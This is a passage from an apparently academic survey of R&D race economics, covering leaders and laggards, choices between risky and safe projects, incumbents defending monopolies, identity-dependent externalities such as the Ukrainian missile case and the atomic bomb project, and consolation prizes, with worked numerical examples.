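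A firm's effort is proportional to the profit it expects to gain from its next success, allowing for what happens afterwards. For level firms, this gain can be large because tough price competition keeps their current profits low, and moving one step ahead lets a firm escape that competition. Economists call this the escape-competition effect. A leader that already earns nearly all the profit available has much less to gain, because its new product would mostly replace profits it already has. Economists call this the replacement effect.

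In the simplest case, innovations are so large that a one-step lead gives the leader almost the whole market. The leader then does no research, because a second step would add almost no profit and would not protect the lead. The laggard could still catch up with one success.

The table below applies Aghion and colleagues' equations to this case. Customers spend 1 a year in the industry, the interest rate is 0.1, and research at rate x costs x²/2 a year. Level firms each earn a profit of 0.33 a year under weaker competition and 0.09 under tougher competition.

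| | Effort of each level firm | Laggard's effort | Leader's effort | Share of time level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker competition | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0 | 22% |
| Tougher competition | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0 | 18% |
| Weaker competition, with imitation | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0 | 39% |

Tougher competition makes level firms work harder but discourages the laggard, because catching up is worth less. In the last row, the laggard can also catch up by copying, at a rate of 0.5 a year on top of its own research. Leads then end sooner, and every firm that does research does less of it. But the firms are level more often, and level firms are the ones that advance the technology, so new advances come about 0.54 times a year instead of 0.47. Aghion and colleagues find that a little imitation usually speeds up growth for this reason, while a lot always slows it.

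When innovations are very small, a leader works about as hard as a firm that is level with its rival, almost regardless of the size of its lead. If customers see the products as different, the laggard's effort is roughly proportional to the number of steps it is behind, because one success closes the whole gap. A laggard three steps behind works about three times as hard as the leader. If the products are identical, level firms earn no profit, so drawing level brings no immediate reward and the laggard does almost no research.

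Imitation may also change how productive a laggard's research is. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, study this in a contest where both firms choose their effort once and the leader is the firm that invests more. When patents are strong, the leader's extra research makes its rival's research less effective. When knowledge spreads through copying, licensing or staff who change jobs, the leader's extra research can make its rival's more effective, so the leader would help its rival by working harder.

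### A leader that puts off the work

In these models the leader has good reason to ease off, but a leader may instead ease off because it procrastinates. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2025) studies a contest with a deadline in which each player needs two breakthroughs. The leader already has one but is present-biased, meaning that it gives immediate costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones. The laggard has none and weighs present and future equally.

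In equilibrium, the leader waits until a certain date and then works until the contest ends. The laggard works from the beginning but gives up if it has not made its first breakthrough by a certain date. If the organiser announces that breakthrough, the leader starts working earlier.

The leader's delay is easiest to see without a rival. Suppose a player has four years to make one more breakthrough and win a prize of 100. Work costs 20 a year, and the breakthrough arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year while the player works. A player without present bias would work from the start. Now suppose the player values everything in the future at 60 per cent of its worth. Early on, it will probably have time to win later, so working now seems to gain little. That fallback loses value as the deadline approaches, and the player starts work when 1.6 years are left. This gives it a 56 per cent chance of winning,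 compared with 86 per cent if it had worked throughout.

Chen and Liu argue that this pattern requires a deadline, but that present bias is not the only possible cause of the late start. Uncertainty about the prize's value can also upset an early lead. Arnold, Möller and Roux (2025) show in *The Last Shall Be First* that leaders and laggards may revise their estimates of that value in opposite directions, so the firm with the early advantage is not always the most likely to win.

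### What easing off costs the leader

A leader that cuts its effort because less is needed is still doing what is best for itself. In the fixed-stock example, the leader works at 0.527 and wins 58 per cent of the time. If it had stayed at 0.696 while the laggard worked at 0.750, it would have won 61 per cent of the time, but the extra research would have cost more than the higher chance of winning was worth.

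A leader that stops research to check its results or make its product safer gives up some of its advantage. If this leader did no new research until the race ended, its chance of winning would fall to 40 per cent and its value from 47.3 to 37.0. Its existing stock of knowledge would no longer be enough to keep it ahead. In Doraszelski's full model, a pause would also shrink that stock, by about 18 per cent in a year at his main rate of forgetting. A falling research budget therefore does not show whether a leader is risking its lead. That depends on whether its effort has fallen below the level that would serve it best in the race.

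The table sets out which firm works harder under each assumption.

| Assumption | Who works harder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative knowledge, constant or diminishing returns | Laggard | The leader's stock does part of the work |
| Cumulative knowledge, increasing returns | Often the leader early on, then the laggard | Extra knowledge is worth most to a firm that already has some, until its stock is large |
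| Stages leading to one prize | Leader | Its next success wins the prize, while the laggard's only draws level |
| Endless race with luck | A laggard, or a leader that is far enough ahead | One wants to regain the lead and the other to make it permanent |
| Step-by-step innovation, large steps | Laggard | The leader already earns nearly all the profit |
| Step-by-step innovation, small steps | Laggard if products differ and it is several steps behind; leader if products are identical | One success closes the whole gap, but drawing level pays nothing when products are identical |
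| Easy imitation, added to step-by-step innovation | Same order as without it, with less effort from both | A lead lasts a shorter time, and the laggard can catch up by copying |
| Deadline and a present-biased leader | Laggard early, leader late | The leader puts off its work until the deadline is close |

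## Safe and risky projects for leaders and laggards

Of two laboratories with the same budget, one may work on a modest improvement that will almost certainly succeed while the other tries a long shot. The models in this section hold spending fixed and let firms choose how risky their projects are. In most of them, the laggard should choose the risky project and the leader the safe one, but some give the opposite result, and the usual result weakens when the leader has many rivals.

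### A single round

Suppose a laggard is one unit behind a leader whose result is certain, and one round of research remains. The laggard needs to advance more than one unit to win, and its progress is normally distributed with an average of zero. If the standard deviation is 1, it wins about 16 per cent of the time. If it picks a riskier project with the same average and a standard deviation of 3, it wins about 37 per cent of the time. The riskier project also produces much worse failures, but losing by five units is no worse for the laggard than losing by one.

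The laggard would even accept lower average progress to get this extra variance. With a standard deviation of 3, it could give up two units of expected progress and still win 16 per cent of the time. Variance alone cannot make it the favourite, however, because its chance of winning approaches but never reaches 50 per cent as variance increases.

The leader can do little to counter a laggard's gamble by playing safe. If the leader's result also had a standard deviation of 1, a cautious laggard would win 24 per cent of the time and a gambling one 38 per cent. Making the leader's result certain cuts the cautious laggard's chance to 16 per cent but the gambler's only to 37 per cent.

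Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, similarly find that in contests with several rounds, a contestant should choose as much variability as possible in a weak position and as little as possible in a strong one. In between, a moderate amount is sometimes best. Research managers may not follow this advice. In *The Risk of Caution*, Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2020) asked master's students in a business and technology programme to choose between research projects, and most chose the less risky ones even though the rewards favoured risk.

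### Repeated gambles

In a longer race, failure can hurt a firm because falling further behind may make it harder to recover later. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, studied a race with no last period in which firms choose between a low-variance and a high-variance technology. He found conditions under which the leader still chooses the safe technology and the laggard the risky one. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, modeled the gap between the firms as changing continuously. The firms' choices affect how much the gap varies but not its average movement, and each firm's current profit depends on the gap.

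The value of a position in such a game satisfies a short equation. Let x be a firm's lead (negative if it is behind), p(x) its yearly profit at that gap, r the interest rate, and s the variance that the two firms together add to the gap each year. If v(x) is the value of the position, measured as an average yearly profit, then

v(x) = p(x) + (s/2r)·v″(x)

The last term, v″(x), is the curvature of the value. The firm wants more variance when v″ is positive, because a step forward then gains it more than a step back would lose, and less variance when v″ is negative. In the equation, v″ is positive exactly when v is greater than p, so a firm should take more risk when its average future looks better than its present.

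If profits have an upper and a lower limit, a firm far behind already earns close to the minimum, so it has little to lose and chooses risky projects. A firm far ahead earns close to the maximum and chooses safe ones. Anderson and Cabral prove this for patient firms. An impatient firm gives little weight to future profits, so its choice depends on how current profits change with the gap between the firms.

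Suppose the firm that is ahead earns 1 a year, the other earns nothing, and the interest rate is 0.1. A safe project adds a variance of 1 a year to the gap between the firms, and a risky one adds 9 (standard deviations of 1 and 3).

| Laggard's distance behind | Value to the laggard if both always play safe | Value if whichever firm is behind gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 3 units | 0.19 | 0.33 |
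| 10 units | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The two firms' values always add up to 1 here, so whatever the laggard gains by gambling comes from the leader.

### When the leader gambles

The pattern reverses if firms are impatient and profits rise more and more steeply with the lead. Suppose level firms earn 50 each, a firm one step ahead earns 60 and its rival 40, and a firm two steps ahead earns 100 and its rival nothing. If firms care only about next year's profit, a leader one step ahead would accept an even chance of moving one step forward or back, because it would average 75 instead of 60. The laggard would average 25 instead of 40 from the same gamble, so it would play safe.

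Level firms may both want to gamble. Anderson and Cabral give a condition under which both take risks while neither is far ahead, so that a dominant firm emerges quickly. Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race shows why this could suit both firms, although spending is not fixed in their model. In the worked example of that race, tossing a coin for the first stage would be worth 29.3 to each firm, compared with 18.0 for racing, because it would spare them the cost of competing.

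The option to quit changes the laggard's behavior in *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023), where each player has a safe move that brings steady progress and a risky one with an uncertain result. The laggard quits if the leader gets far enough ahead. Until then it takes the risky move, however low its average return, because steady progress cannot close the gap on a rival that is also progressing steadily.

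If the risky move has a moderate return, the leader in Liu's model also takes it when the laggard is close to quitting, because one lucky jump could make the laggard quit and end the contest. In the one-round example, the leader would play safe at this point because the rival cannot quit.

### Copying the laggard

A cautious leader may be able to keep its lead by using the same research method as the laggard. If the method either works for both firms or fails for both, the gap between them stays the same. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models this choice with the example of two laboratories deciding which ceramic to test as a superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance. Each firm has a fixed budget and picks one of two research paths in each period. Success moves it up one step. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, while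 firms on different paths succeed or fail independently. The two firms' profits add up to a constant, so a wider gap benefits one firm only at the other's expense.

When the two paths are equally promising and the leader is far ahead, the leader wants to choose the laggard's path and the laggard wants to choose a different one. Being predictable would put either at a disadvantage, so each picks a path at random with equal chances. If one path is slightly better, the leader chooses it more than half the time and the laggard less than half the time. The laggard therefore makes less progress on average, and the expected gap widens.

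A one-period version shows how this happens. Suppose the better path succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. The leader is one step ahead, and the laggard cares only about drawing level, which requires it to succeed while the leader fails. This cannot happen if both take the same path. The chance is 30 per cent if the laggard takes the better path and the leader the worse one, and 20 per cent if the paths are reversed.

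In equilibrium the leader takes the better path 60 per cent of the time and the laggard 40 per cent. The laggard catches up 12 per cent of the time. On average it advances 0.44 of a step and the leader 0.46, so it falls further behind even though both firms spend the same amount and can use the same methods.

Each firm has reason to hide its choice from its rival. If the leader could see the laggard's choice first, it would always copy that choice, and the laggard would never catch up. If the laggard could see the leader's choice first, it would take the other path and draw level 20 per cent of the time. Cabral conjectured, but did not prove, that seeing the rival's choice would help in the same way in his full model.

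He also found limits to the result. If one path is much better than the other, both firms take it, because a laggard on the poor path would probably fall even further behind. The gap can narrow on average when firms are impatient, the lead is small and profits rise more steeply as the lead grows. The result may also reverse if the firms' outcomes are more closely linked on the worse path.

A laggard that tries something different may benefit everyone else. In the example, at least one firm would succeed half the time if both took the better path, compared with 70 per cent of the time if they took different paths. Denrell and Fang's *Competition, Shifting Leadership, and Industry Progress* simulates an industry in which firms copy only the best performer. Firms that start at similar levels make more progress than firms that start behind one dominant leader. When the lead changes hands, firms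 pick up practices from several sources. When one firm keeps the lead, the others copy its poor practices too, and the better practices of weaker firms die out. The simulation leaves out independent experiments by individual firms, which would replace some of the lost variety.

Firms can also differ in how well they use a new method. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, model two firms that choose between a traditional method and an innovative one that is either good for both or bad for both. The firms' choices match those of a cartel maximising joint profit only if they are equally able to exploit the innovative method when it is good.

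### Crazy ideas

The laggard may also try an unpromising method because the usual one has become too hard to learn. Andrews (2016), in *Two Ways to the Top*, suggests this explanation for a famous discovery in superconductivity. In the mid-1980s, most scientists in the field expected organic compounds to give the best results. Bednorz and Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, were not experts in organic compounds, and learning that subject took more and more effort. They instead tried perovskites, a family of oxygen compounds, and found superconductivity at 30 kelvin, far above the previous record.

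In Andrews's model, two firms compete on a quality ladder, a sequence of better and better versions of a product. A laggard needs only one success to jump past the leader, however far behind it is. It can use a "standard" technology, whose cost per unit of effort rises with the gap because the laggard has to learn what the leader already knows. Or it can use a "crazy" technology, which is less likely to succeed for the same effort but costs the same at any gap. The firms also choose how much effort to put in, so spending is no longer fixed.

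The laggard starts with the standard technology and switches to the crazy one once it is far enough behind. If the crazy technology yields half as many successes for the same effort, the standard one must cost more than twice as much per unit of effort before switching is worthwhile. Once it switches, the laggard does not switch back until it succeeds.

Once the laggard has switched to the crazy technology, its effort no longer depends on the gap, so the leader cannot discourage it by pulling further ahead. If the crazy technology becomes slightly cheaper, the laggard has less to fear from falling far behind and the leader gains less from a big lead, so in Andrews's simulations both firms make less effort when the gap is small. The firms then spend less time in positions where the laggard uses the crazy technology, even though it is cheaper, partly because a laggard using it works harder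 and escapes sooner.

In Cabral's model, a laggard avoids the leader's path even if it could follow that path just as well. But in Andrews's model, a laggard would use the standard method if it could do so cheaply, so teaching laggards the leader's methods should lead them to return to the standard one.

### More than one rival

Cabral considered his model's assumption of two players important, and he compared the model to sailing. When only two boats race, the leader can cover the other by matching its course so that both get the same wind. The best strategy is much more complicated against a whole fleet, because the leader can copy one rival but the others may go elsewhere.

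Extra rivals can also give the leader a reason to gamble. Suppose ten equal firms compete for one prize and each firm's result has a standard deviation of 1, so each wins 10 per cent of the time. If one firm raises its standard deviation to 3, its chance of winning rises to about 31 per cent. If that firm starts one unit ahead of the other nine, it wins about 34 per cent of the time by playing safe with a standard deviation of 1 and 44 per cent by gambling with 3, because the best of nine rivals' results is usually more than one unit above their average. With three rivals instead of nine, it would do slightly better to play safe.

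### Second prizes

*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* gives a general rule for contests with a fixed share of winners. A riskier performance is better when fewer than half the contestants win, and a safer one when more than half do. If nine of the ten equal firms won prizes, the firm that raised its standard deviation to 3 would cut its chance of a prize from 90 to 69 per cent.

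With only two firms, a fixed payment to the loser doesn't affect the laggard's choice of project, since the laggard gets it however badly it loses, but a reward for finishing close behind does. In the one-round example, suppose the winner gets 100 and a losing laggard gets 60 if it finishes within two units of the leader. The safe project is then worth 56.8 to the laggard and the risky one 52.6. The laggard plays safe whenever a close second place is worth more than half the prize, because the risky project could leave it too far behind to get that reward.

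Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, studied contests in which contestants choose their effort as well as their risk. They found that giving the whole prize to the winner, with no second prize, maximises expected effort under a wide range of cost assumptions. An organiser who wanted both hard work and cautious projects would therefore have to trade one against the other.

Effort can also change which projects a favourite prefers. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments* (2025) finds that a player that believes it has a large advantage chooses low risk, while one that believes its advantage is modest chooses high risk. A plausible reason is that luck makes effort less decisive, so both players exert less. A slight favourite may accept a smaller chance of winning so that it can exert less effort.

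### Gambles that harm others

The gamble in the one-round example adds 21 percentage points to the laggard's chance of winning and takes them from the leader. If the prize is worth 100 to either firm, the firms together gain nothing, so any harm the gamble causes outside the race is a net loss.

Suppose the risky project causes an accident whenever it fails to win, which happens 63 per cent of the time. If the laggard paid for all the damage, it would gamble only if an accident cost less than about 33. If it paid for a tenth of the damage, it would gamble as long as the total was less than about 330. A firm far behind in a race may also have few assets left to pay compensation, which weakens the deterrent further.

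*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) applies this reasoning to states, which may deploy new technologies before they have had time to find the early errors. It cites a long line of research in which competition and harm to others together increase risk-taking. In *Racing To Ruin*, a firm can have a similar incentive even when an accident would hurt every competitor, because the firm bears only its own share of the loss.

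## Racing to stop a particular rival from winning

In the basic race, a loser gets nothing and loses only what it spent on research, but many real losers are worse off. A company may lose an existing monopoly to the firm that wins the next patent, and a country at war may face an enemy with a new weapon. These competitors race partly to win the prize and partly to keep a rival from winning it.

### What an incumbent has to lose

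In the simplest case, an incumbent already sells a product, and a challenger can enter the market only by winning a new patent. Suppose the incumbent's monopoly is worth 25 and a new product would be worth 100 to whichever firm sold it. The challenger would gain the full 100 by inventing the new product, but the incumbent would gain only 75 because it would lose its old profits. This replacement effect also explains why leaders ease off in step-by-step innovation. Parra (2019), in *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, traces it to a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow.

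Arrow's comparison leaves out what happens to the incumbent if the challenger makes the discovery. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modelled the race as an auction in which the patent goes to the firm willing to spend most on research. Let M be the value of the incumbent's business if it wins, and let D₁ and D₂ be the values of the incumbent's and the challenger's businesses if the challenger wins and they share the market. Competition lowers prices, so a monopolist earns more than two competitors earn together:

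M > D₁ + D₂, and therefore M − D₁ > D₂

The left side of the second inequality is the most the incumbent would pay for the patent, and the right side is the most the challenger would pay. Economists call the incumbent's extra willingness to pay the "efficiency effect."

Under Vickers's profit formulas for a market with a straight-line demand curve, if a monopoly is worth 90, two equally efficient firms that compete by choosing how much to produce would each have a business worth 40. The incumbent would therefore bid up to 50 for the patent, the difference between 90 and 40, while the challenger would bid up to 40. The incumbent wins by paying 40 and keeps a net 50, compared with 40 if it had let the challenger in. The incumbent would buy the patent even if the technology were no better than its own and the patent's only value were in letting a challenger enter, and it might never use the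 technology.

This conclusion can fail if there are several ways into the market. If any one of N patents would let the challenger in, the incumbent has to win them all to keep it out, which is profitable only if M − D₁ > N·D₂. In the example, the incumbent would defend one patent but not two. If tougher competition reduced the value of each firm's business after entry to 20, the incumbent would defend up to three.

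The result also weakens if the winner can sell the patent. A challenger that won could sell it to the incumbent at some price between 40 and 50, because both would gain from preserving the monopoly. Winning is then worth that price to either firm, since the challenger would receive it and the incumbent would avoid paying it. Salant (1982) argues in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that the firm that is better at research then wins. Vickers doubted that this often matters in practice, since competition authorities would rarely allow a sale that preserved a monopoly.

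### When the challenger works harder

An auction model leaves out the time a discovery takes. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replaced the auction with a race like Lee and Wilde's and found that the incumbent does less research than the challenger and is less likely to win.

Her result, first published in 1983, is clearest when the innovation is drastic, meaning so good that the winner takes the whole market. Losing then costs the incumbent its entire business, so in an auction both firms would bid the full prize V. In a race, the incumbent also earns its old profit, π a year, until somebody makes the discovery. Its value v satisfies

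r·v = π + h(V − v) − H·v − c(h)

where h is its own success rate and H the challenger's. The challenger's equation is the same without π. Each firm still sets c′(h) = V − v, and the old profit raises the incumbent's v, so it has less to gain from a discovery today. By going a little slower, it makes its old profits last longer.

For innovations that are not drastic, the efficiency effect works in the opposite direction. The table uses the research costs and interest rate from the earlier example. In the first row, the incumbent earns 2.5 a year and the new product is worth 100. In the other two rows, the patent only allows entry into the market, and the incumbent earns 9 a year, so its monopoly is worth 90.

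| | Incumbent's success rate | Challenger's success rate | Challenger's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic innovation | 0.678 | 0.692 | 51% |
| Entry ticket, each business worth 40 after entry | 0.274 | 0.289 | 51% |
| Entry ticket, each business worth 20 after entry | 0.284 | 0.165 | 37% |

In the second row, the incumbent would outbid the challenger 50 to 40 in an auction, yet it does slightly less research. It wants the patent only to keep the challenger out, and would do no research if the challenger did none. In the third row, entry would hurt the incumbent so much that it does much more research than the challenger.

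The gap in the first row is tiny because the race lasts only about nine months on average, so the incumbent has little existing profit to protect. If research cost ten times as much, the race would last about six and a half years, and the challenger would spend about 27 per cent more than the incumbent. Reinganum's result should therefore matter most where discoveries take longer.

Reinganum attributed the difference between her result and Gilbert and Newbery's to uncertainty. Vickers thought this overstated the role of uncertainty, because the two models also differ in who moves first. Gilbert and Newbery had found an example without uncertainty in which the firms move at the same time and the challenger is more likely to win.

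In *Innovation by Leaders*, Etro studies an incumbent that commits to a research budget before its rivals choose theirs. If the number of rivals is fixed, the incumbent does even less research than in Reinganum's race, because its rivals respond by slowing down too, which prolongs its old profits. If anyone can enter, the incumbent does more research than any challenger. New firms take up any profitable research it leaves undone, so its budget doesn't affect when the discovery arrives. It therefore can't prolong its old profits by going slowly, and the replacement effect disappears.

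Patent law can also shift the replacement effect to the challenger. In Parra's model, a challenger whose invention infringes the incumbent's patent must compensate the incumbent for its lost profits. If courts enforce patents strongly enough against later inventions, challengers do less research than the incumbent throughout the life of its patent. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) tries to separate these motives using data on disk-drive makers.

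### When either firm would suffer from losing

So far only the incumbent has had something to lose. In the worked example of two identical firms, suppose each now loses 50 if the other wins, in addition to missing the prize of 100. Each firm's value then satisfies

r·v = h(100 − v) − H(v + 50) − 50h²

In equilibrium, each firm's success rate rises from 0.696 to 1, and the value of the race to each firm falls from 30.4 to zero. The discovery takes six months on average. Each firm's expected discounted gain from the prize is 47.6, which is offset by an expected loss of 23.8 from its rival's chance of winning and 23.8 in research costs.

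Each firm is therefore no better off than if the discovery had been impossible. But quitting would leave either firm worse off. If one quit, the other would continue alone at a rate of 0.358, and the quitter's expected loss would be about 39. If the remaining firm kept working at a rate of 1.0, the quitter's expected loss would be about 45.

The firms would do best jointly if each worked at a rate of about 0.179, which would make the race worth 16 to each. Racing firms work more than five times as fast as is best for them jointly, compared with about two and a half times as fast when there is no loss from a rival's win. If losing cost 100, a win by one firm would cost the other as much as the winner gained, and the firms would do best jointly if neither started. They would still race, at a rate of 1.32 each, and each would expect to lose about 32.

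Vickers and Christopher Harris also studied a race in which one player's only aim is to stop its rival from getting the prize. They found that this aim gives the player a strategic advantage.

### Paying to keep an object from a rival

With three or more competitors, a loser's payoff can also depend on which rival wins, an effect economists call an identity-dependent externality. The standard treatment, *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996), models a sale rather than a race. A seller has one object and several possible buyers. Each buyer has a value for owning the object and suffers a loss that depends on which other buyer gets it.

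The idea came from the case of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons, and a further $200 million.

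For example, suppose country X values a weapon at 30. Two powers, A and B, don't want it for themselves, but A would lose 40 and B would lose 25 if X had it. In an ordinary auction, A would outbid X and pay about 30, and B would be protected for nothing. The seller can do better with a different offer:

- If both powers pay, the seller keeps the weapon. A pays 40 and B pays 25.
- If either power refuses to pay, the seller gives the weapon to X.

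Each power then pays an amount equal to its whole loss, because refusing would leave it just as badly off. The seller collects 65, more than twice what it would get from the auction, and keeps the weapon. The powers end up no better off than if X had got it. In practice the seller would ask for slightly less, so that each power strictly preferred to pay.

Jehiel and colleagues prove that no other procedure earns the seller more in equilibrium, apart from a negligible rounding term. The seller threatens each buyer that, if it stays away, the seller will make the sale that would hurt it most. Each buyer therefore pays an amount equal to that worst loss. The seller should sell only if some buyer's value is greater than the total loss its purchase would cause the others. In the example, X's value of 30 is less than the total loss of 65, so the seller makes no sale.

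The threat works because a buyer who refuses to take part still suffers from the outcome. In the paper's phrase, buyers cannot "escape to the moon". Likewise, the firm that quits the race above still expects to lose 39.

If all three countries agreed to refuse, the seller would get nothing, but X would have reason to break the agreement and buy the weapon for just under 30. The powers could prevent this by paying X to stay away. Jehiel and colleagues thought the United States and Russia might well act together, but found it harder to imagine a credible deal in which the United States paid countries not to buy.

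The seller's promise not to sell must also be credible. After collecting 65, it could still sell the weapon to X for 30, and the powers would not pay if they expected this. Ukraine could make its promise credible by destroying the missiles.

The seller earns less when buyers have private information, but the main results still hold. In one example with two buyers, each buyer's value for the object and the loss each would cause the other by getting it are drawn at random between 0 and 1. The seller sells only if one buyer values the object at more than 0.75, compared with 0.5 if neither buyer could harm the other, so it keeps the object 56 per cent of the time instead of 25. Its average revenue is about 1.11 instead of 0.42, and even a buyer with no chance of getting the object pays 0.375. However, the seller sometimes sells to a buyer who gains less than others lose, because the harm a buyer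 will cause others doesn't affect how much that buyer is willing to pay.

The same scheme applies to the incumbent and challenger. If an outside inventor owned the patent needed for entry, it could collect 50 from the incumbent for keeping the patent off the market, but only 40 by auctioning it.

### Contests in which players fear particular winners

In 1993 Bruce Linster extended the Tullock contest to players who care which of their rivals wins. Suppose a left-wing group, a centrist group and a right-wing group spend money to control a policy. Each group loses 50 if a neighbouring group wins, and the left and right lose 100 if the opposite extreme wins. In equilibrium the left and right spend 25 each and the centre spends nothing. The centre has less to lose than the other two, so spending a little would reduce its expected loss by no more than the amount spent.

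The left and right each expect to lose 75, counting their spending. Both would prefer to let the centre win, since each would then lose only 50, but neither can safely stop while the other continues. Klose and Kovenock find a similar pattern in *Extremism Drives Out Moderation*. In their model, radicals spend more per head than centrists, and centrists may spend nothing at all even when they greatly outnumber the radicals.

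All-pay contests usually have only two active players in equilibrium. Klose and Kovenock (2015), in *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities*, find that this result holds if the losses that depend on who wins are small, but need not hold if they are large. Klose, in *All-pay auctions with identity-dependent externalities*, adds that identical players may then earn different payoffs. How hard a player competes therefore depends on which rivals it expects to win, as well as on its own strength.

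### The wartime atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb project began largely out of fear of one rival, Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Britain feared a German bomb much more than an American one, and in 1943 it agreed to combine its work with the American project and sent scientists to the United States.

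Germany was not close to building a bomb. In 1942 its authorities concluded that one could not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists continued on a small scale, mainly trying to build a reactor. The Allies did not know this for certain until late 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made.

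Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. He left at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist who resigned from the project for this reason. The work continued, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

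The worked example may explain why Rotblat and the project reacted so differently. If a feared rival drops out, the remaining firm cuts its rate from 1.0 to 0.358 but continues because it still wants the prize. A firm that only wanted to stop the rival would quit, as Rotblat did. The American government still had a use for the bomb in the war against Japan and had already paid for most of the factories.

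Rotblat later recalled that some of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they worried about their careers. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. If so, the Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the feared rival before the Allies knew that the German effort had failed.

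### When the fear is wrong

A rival's research is usually secret, so firms and governments may fear losing for poor reasons. Suppose one of the two firms in the worked example believes that losing would cost it 50, when it would cost nothing beyond the missed prize. It works at 0.927 instead of 0.696, and its rival speeds up to 0.736 in response. The mistake reduces the firm's true value from 30.4 to 28.2 and its rival's from 30.4 to 26.4. The firm may also take its rival's faster pace as evidence that its fear was justified. If both firms make the mistake, each has a true value of 23.8.

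Ignoring a real danger can do a firm little harm. If the harm from losing is 50 and one firm ignores it, that firm works at 0.736 and its rival, which knows the danger, at 0.927. Both are slightly better off than if they had both raced at 1.0, because the careless firm's slower pace lets its rival slow down too. But if the harm were 400, the firm that ignored it would be worse off by about 33. The case for racing out of fear therefore depends on how bad losing would be, as well as on whether the rival is really close.

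A laboratory's managers usually know more than their funders about what rivals are doing, and they may gain from exaggerating the danger, since a frightening rival helps them get a larger budget. A similar problem arises in Jehiel and colleagues' sale with private information. If one buyer refuses to take part, the seller gives the object to whichever other buyer claims it would harm the refuser most by owning it. If the object were free, the other buyers would have reason to overstate the harm, so the paper has the seller charge the recipient its own value for the object plus the next-highest harm that any other buyer claims.

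## What second place pays and whether laggards stay in

Many firms that lose a race still gain something from it. A drug company that comes second may copy the winning drug, sell a different treatment for the same disease, or buy a licence from the winner. Its researchers also learn from what the winner publishes. These second-place payoffs affect both whether a laggard stays in the race and how hard every firm works, and they can increase one while reducing the other.

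### A consolation prize in the two-stage race

In the worked example of Grossman and Shapiro's race, two firms each needed two discoveries to win 100, and the loser got nothing. Suppose the loser now receives 30 when its rival makes the final discovery. The laggard's equation becomes

r·B = k(E − B) + h(30 − B) − c(k)

The leader still succeeds at rate h, but its success now leaves the laggard with 30.

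| Position | Success rate, loser gets 0 | Success rate, loser gets 30 | Value, loser gets 0 | Value, loser gets 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the first stage (each firm) | 0.352 | 0.283 | 18.0 | 31.0 |
| One stage ahead | 0.469 | 0.407 | 53.1 | 59.3 |
| One stage behind | 0.249 | 0.195 | 5.5 | 27.8 |
| Both at the last stage (each firm) | 0.696 | 0.527 | 30.4 | 47.3 |

The consolation prize lowers effort at every position because it narrows the difference between succeeding and not succeeding. It raises the value of being behind by about 22 and the value of being level by only 17, so the laggard has less to gain from catching up. Once one firm takes the lead, the discovery takes about 2.0 years on average, compared with 1.6 without it. If the 30 for second place came out of the winner's 100 instead of being added to it, firms level at the last stage would work at only 0.338.

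The leader still works about twice as hard as the laggard, and its chance of winning barely changes. The leader may not work harder in every race. *Innovation by leaders without winner-take-all* argues that sharing the reward may change Reinganum's and Etro's predictions about whether leading firms invest less or more than their rivals.

A second-place payoff also reduces the leader's loss from slowing down. The leader loses 9.2 from the one-year pause considered earlier when the loser gets nothing, but only 7.2 when the loser gets 30, because the laggard works more slowly and the leader loses less if the laggard catches up.

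### Who can collect it

The laggard's position is now worth 27.8 instead of 5.5, but whether it stays depends on how that compares with the value of quitting. If only a firm still in the race can collect the 30, quitting is worth nothing and the laggard stays.

Now suppose that any firm can collect the second-place payment of 30, even one that has quit the race. If the laggard quits, the leader continues alone at a rate of 0.358, and the laggard's expected discounted payment is 30 × 0.358 / (0.1 + 0.358), or about 23.5. Staying in the race adds only 4.4 to this, compared with 5.5 when there is no second-place payment, so the payment slightly weakens the laggard's reason to race.

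If each laboratory has an extra fixed cost of 4 a year, a second-place payoff keeps laggards in the race only if they must stay in to collect it. Without any such payoff, a laggard closes. A payoff of 30 that requires an open laboratory makes the laggard's position worth 21.9, so it stays. If the laggard can collect the 30 even if it closes, closing is worth 24.4, so it closes. Even when the payoff requires an open laboratory, it does more to keep the laggard in the race than to encourage research, since a laggard that stayed open but did no research would still have a position worth 17.0.

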